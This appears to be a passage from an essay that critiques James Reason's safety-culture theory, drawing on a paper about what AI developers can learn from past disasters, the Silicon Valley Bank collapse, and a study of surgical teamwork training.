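Another objection is that talk of culture distracts from who has power and who bears the losses. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, repeats the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. The paper argues that culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate but does not carry out those actions. A junior employee may feel free to stop a dangerous operation, but the decision will stand only if the organization is willing to accept the loss.

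Silicon Valley Bank is one example. Its risk department ran a test and found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed. The bank had the information, but acting on it would have meant giving up profitable growth.

Kroll and colleagues also doubt the value of appointing an official critic. In experiments, a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the objections were only part of a procedure. Critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

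Reason's questions for managers address power and money, including budgets, rank and appeals. But his components mainly help managers who want to hear bad news. They do little about managers who would lose a bonus or a product launch by acting on such news, and those managers also decide whether to put the components in place.

### Reason's concession

Reason partly accepted that culture cannot be installed. After explaining how to engineer each component, he wrote that a safety culture is "far more than the sum of its component parts" and saw merit in the view that culture is something an organization "is." But he still thought that an organization must first have the components, and that the rest depended on "organizational chemistry."

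This is a sensible warning to managers, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a company with every component has a disaster, a defender of the theory can always say that the components did not work together properly.

Reason's belief that new practices lead to new attitudes is easier to test. Montgomery and colleagues describe a study of heart and chest surgery teams that received teamwork training. Over a year, errors tended to fall, but the share of staff who felt safe speaking up did not change significantly. With about 70 participants and no clear proof that the training worked, the study cannot show whether Reason is right. A hospital group could run a stronger test by introducing new reporting and disciplinary rules at randomly chosen hospitals first, then comparing attitudes and independently measured harm there with those at hospitals that don't yet have the new rules.
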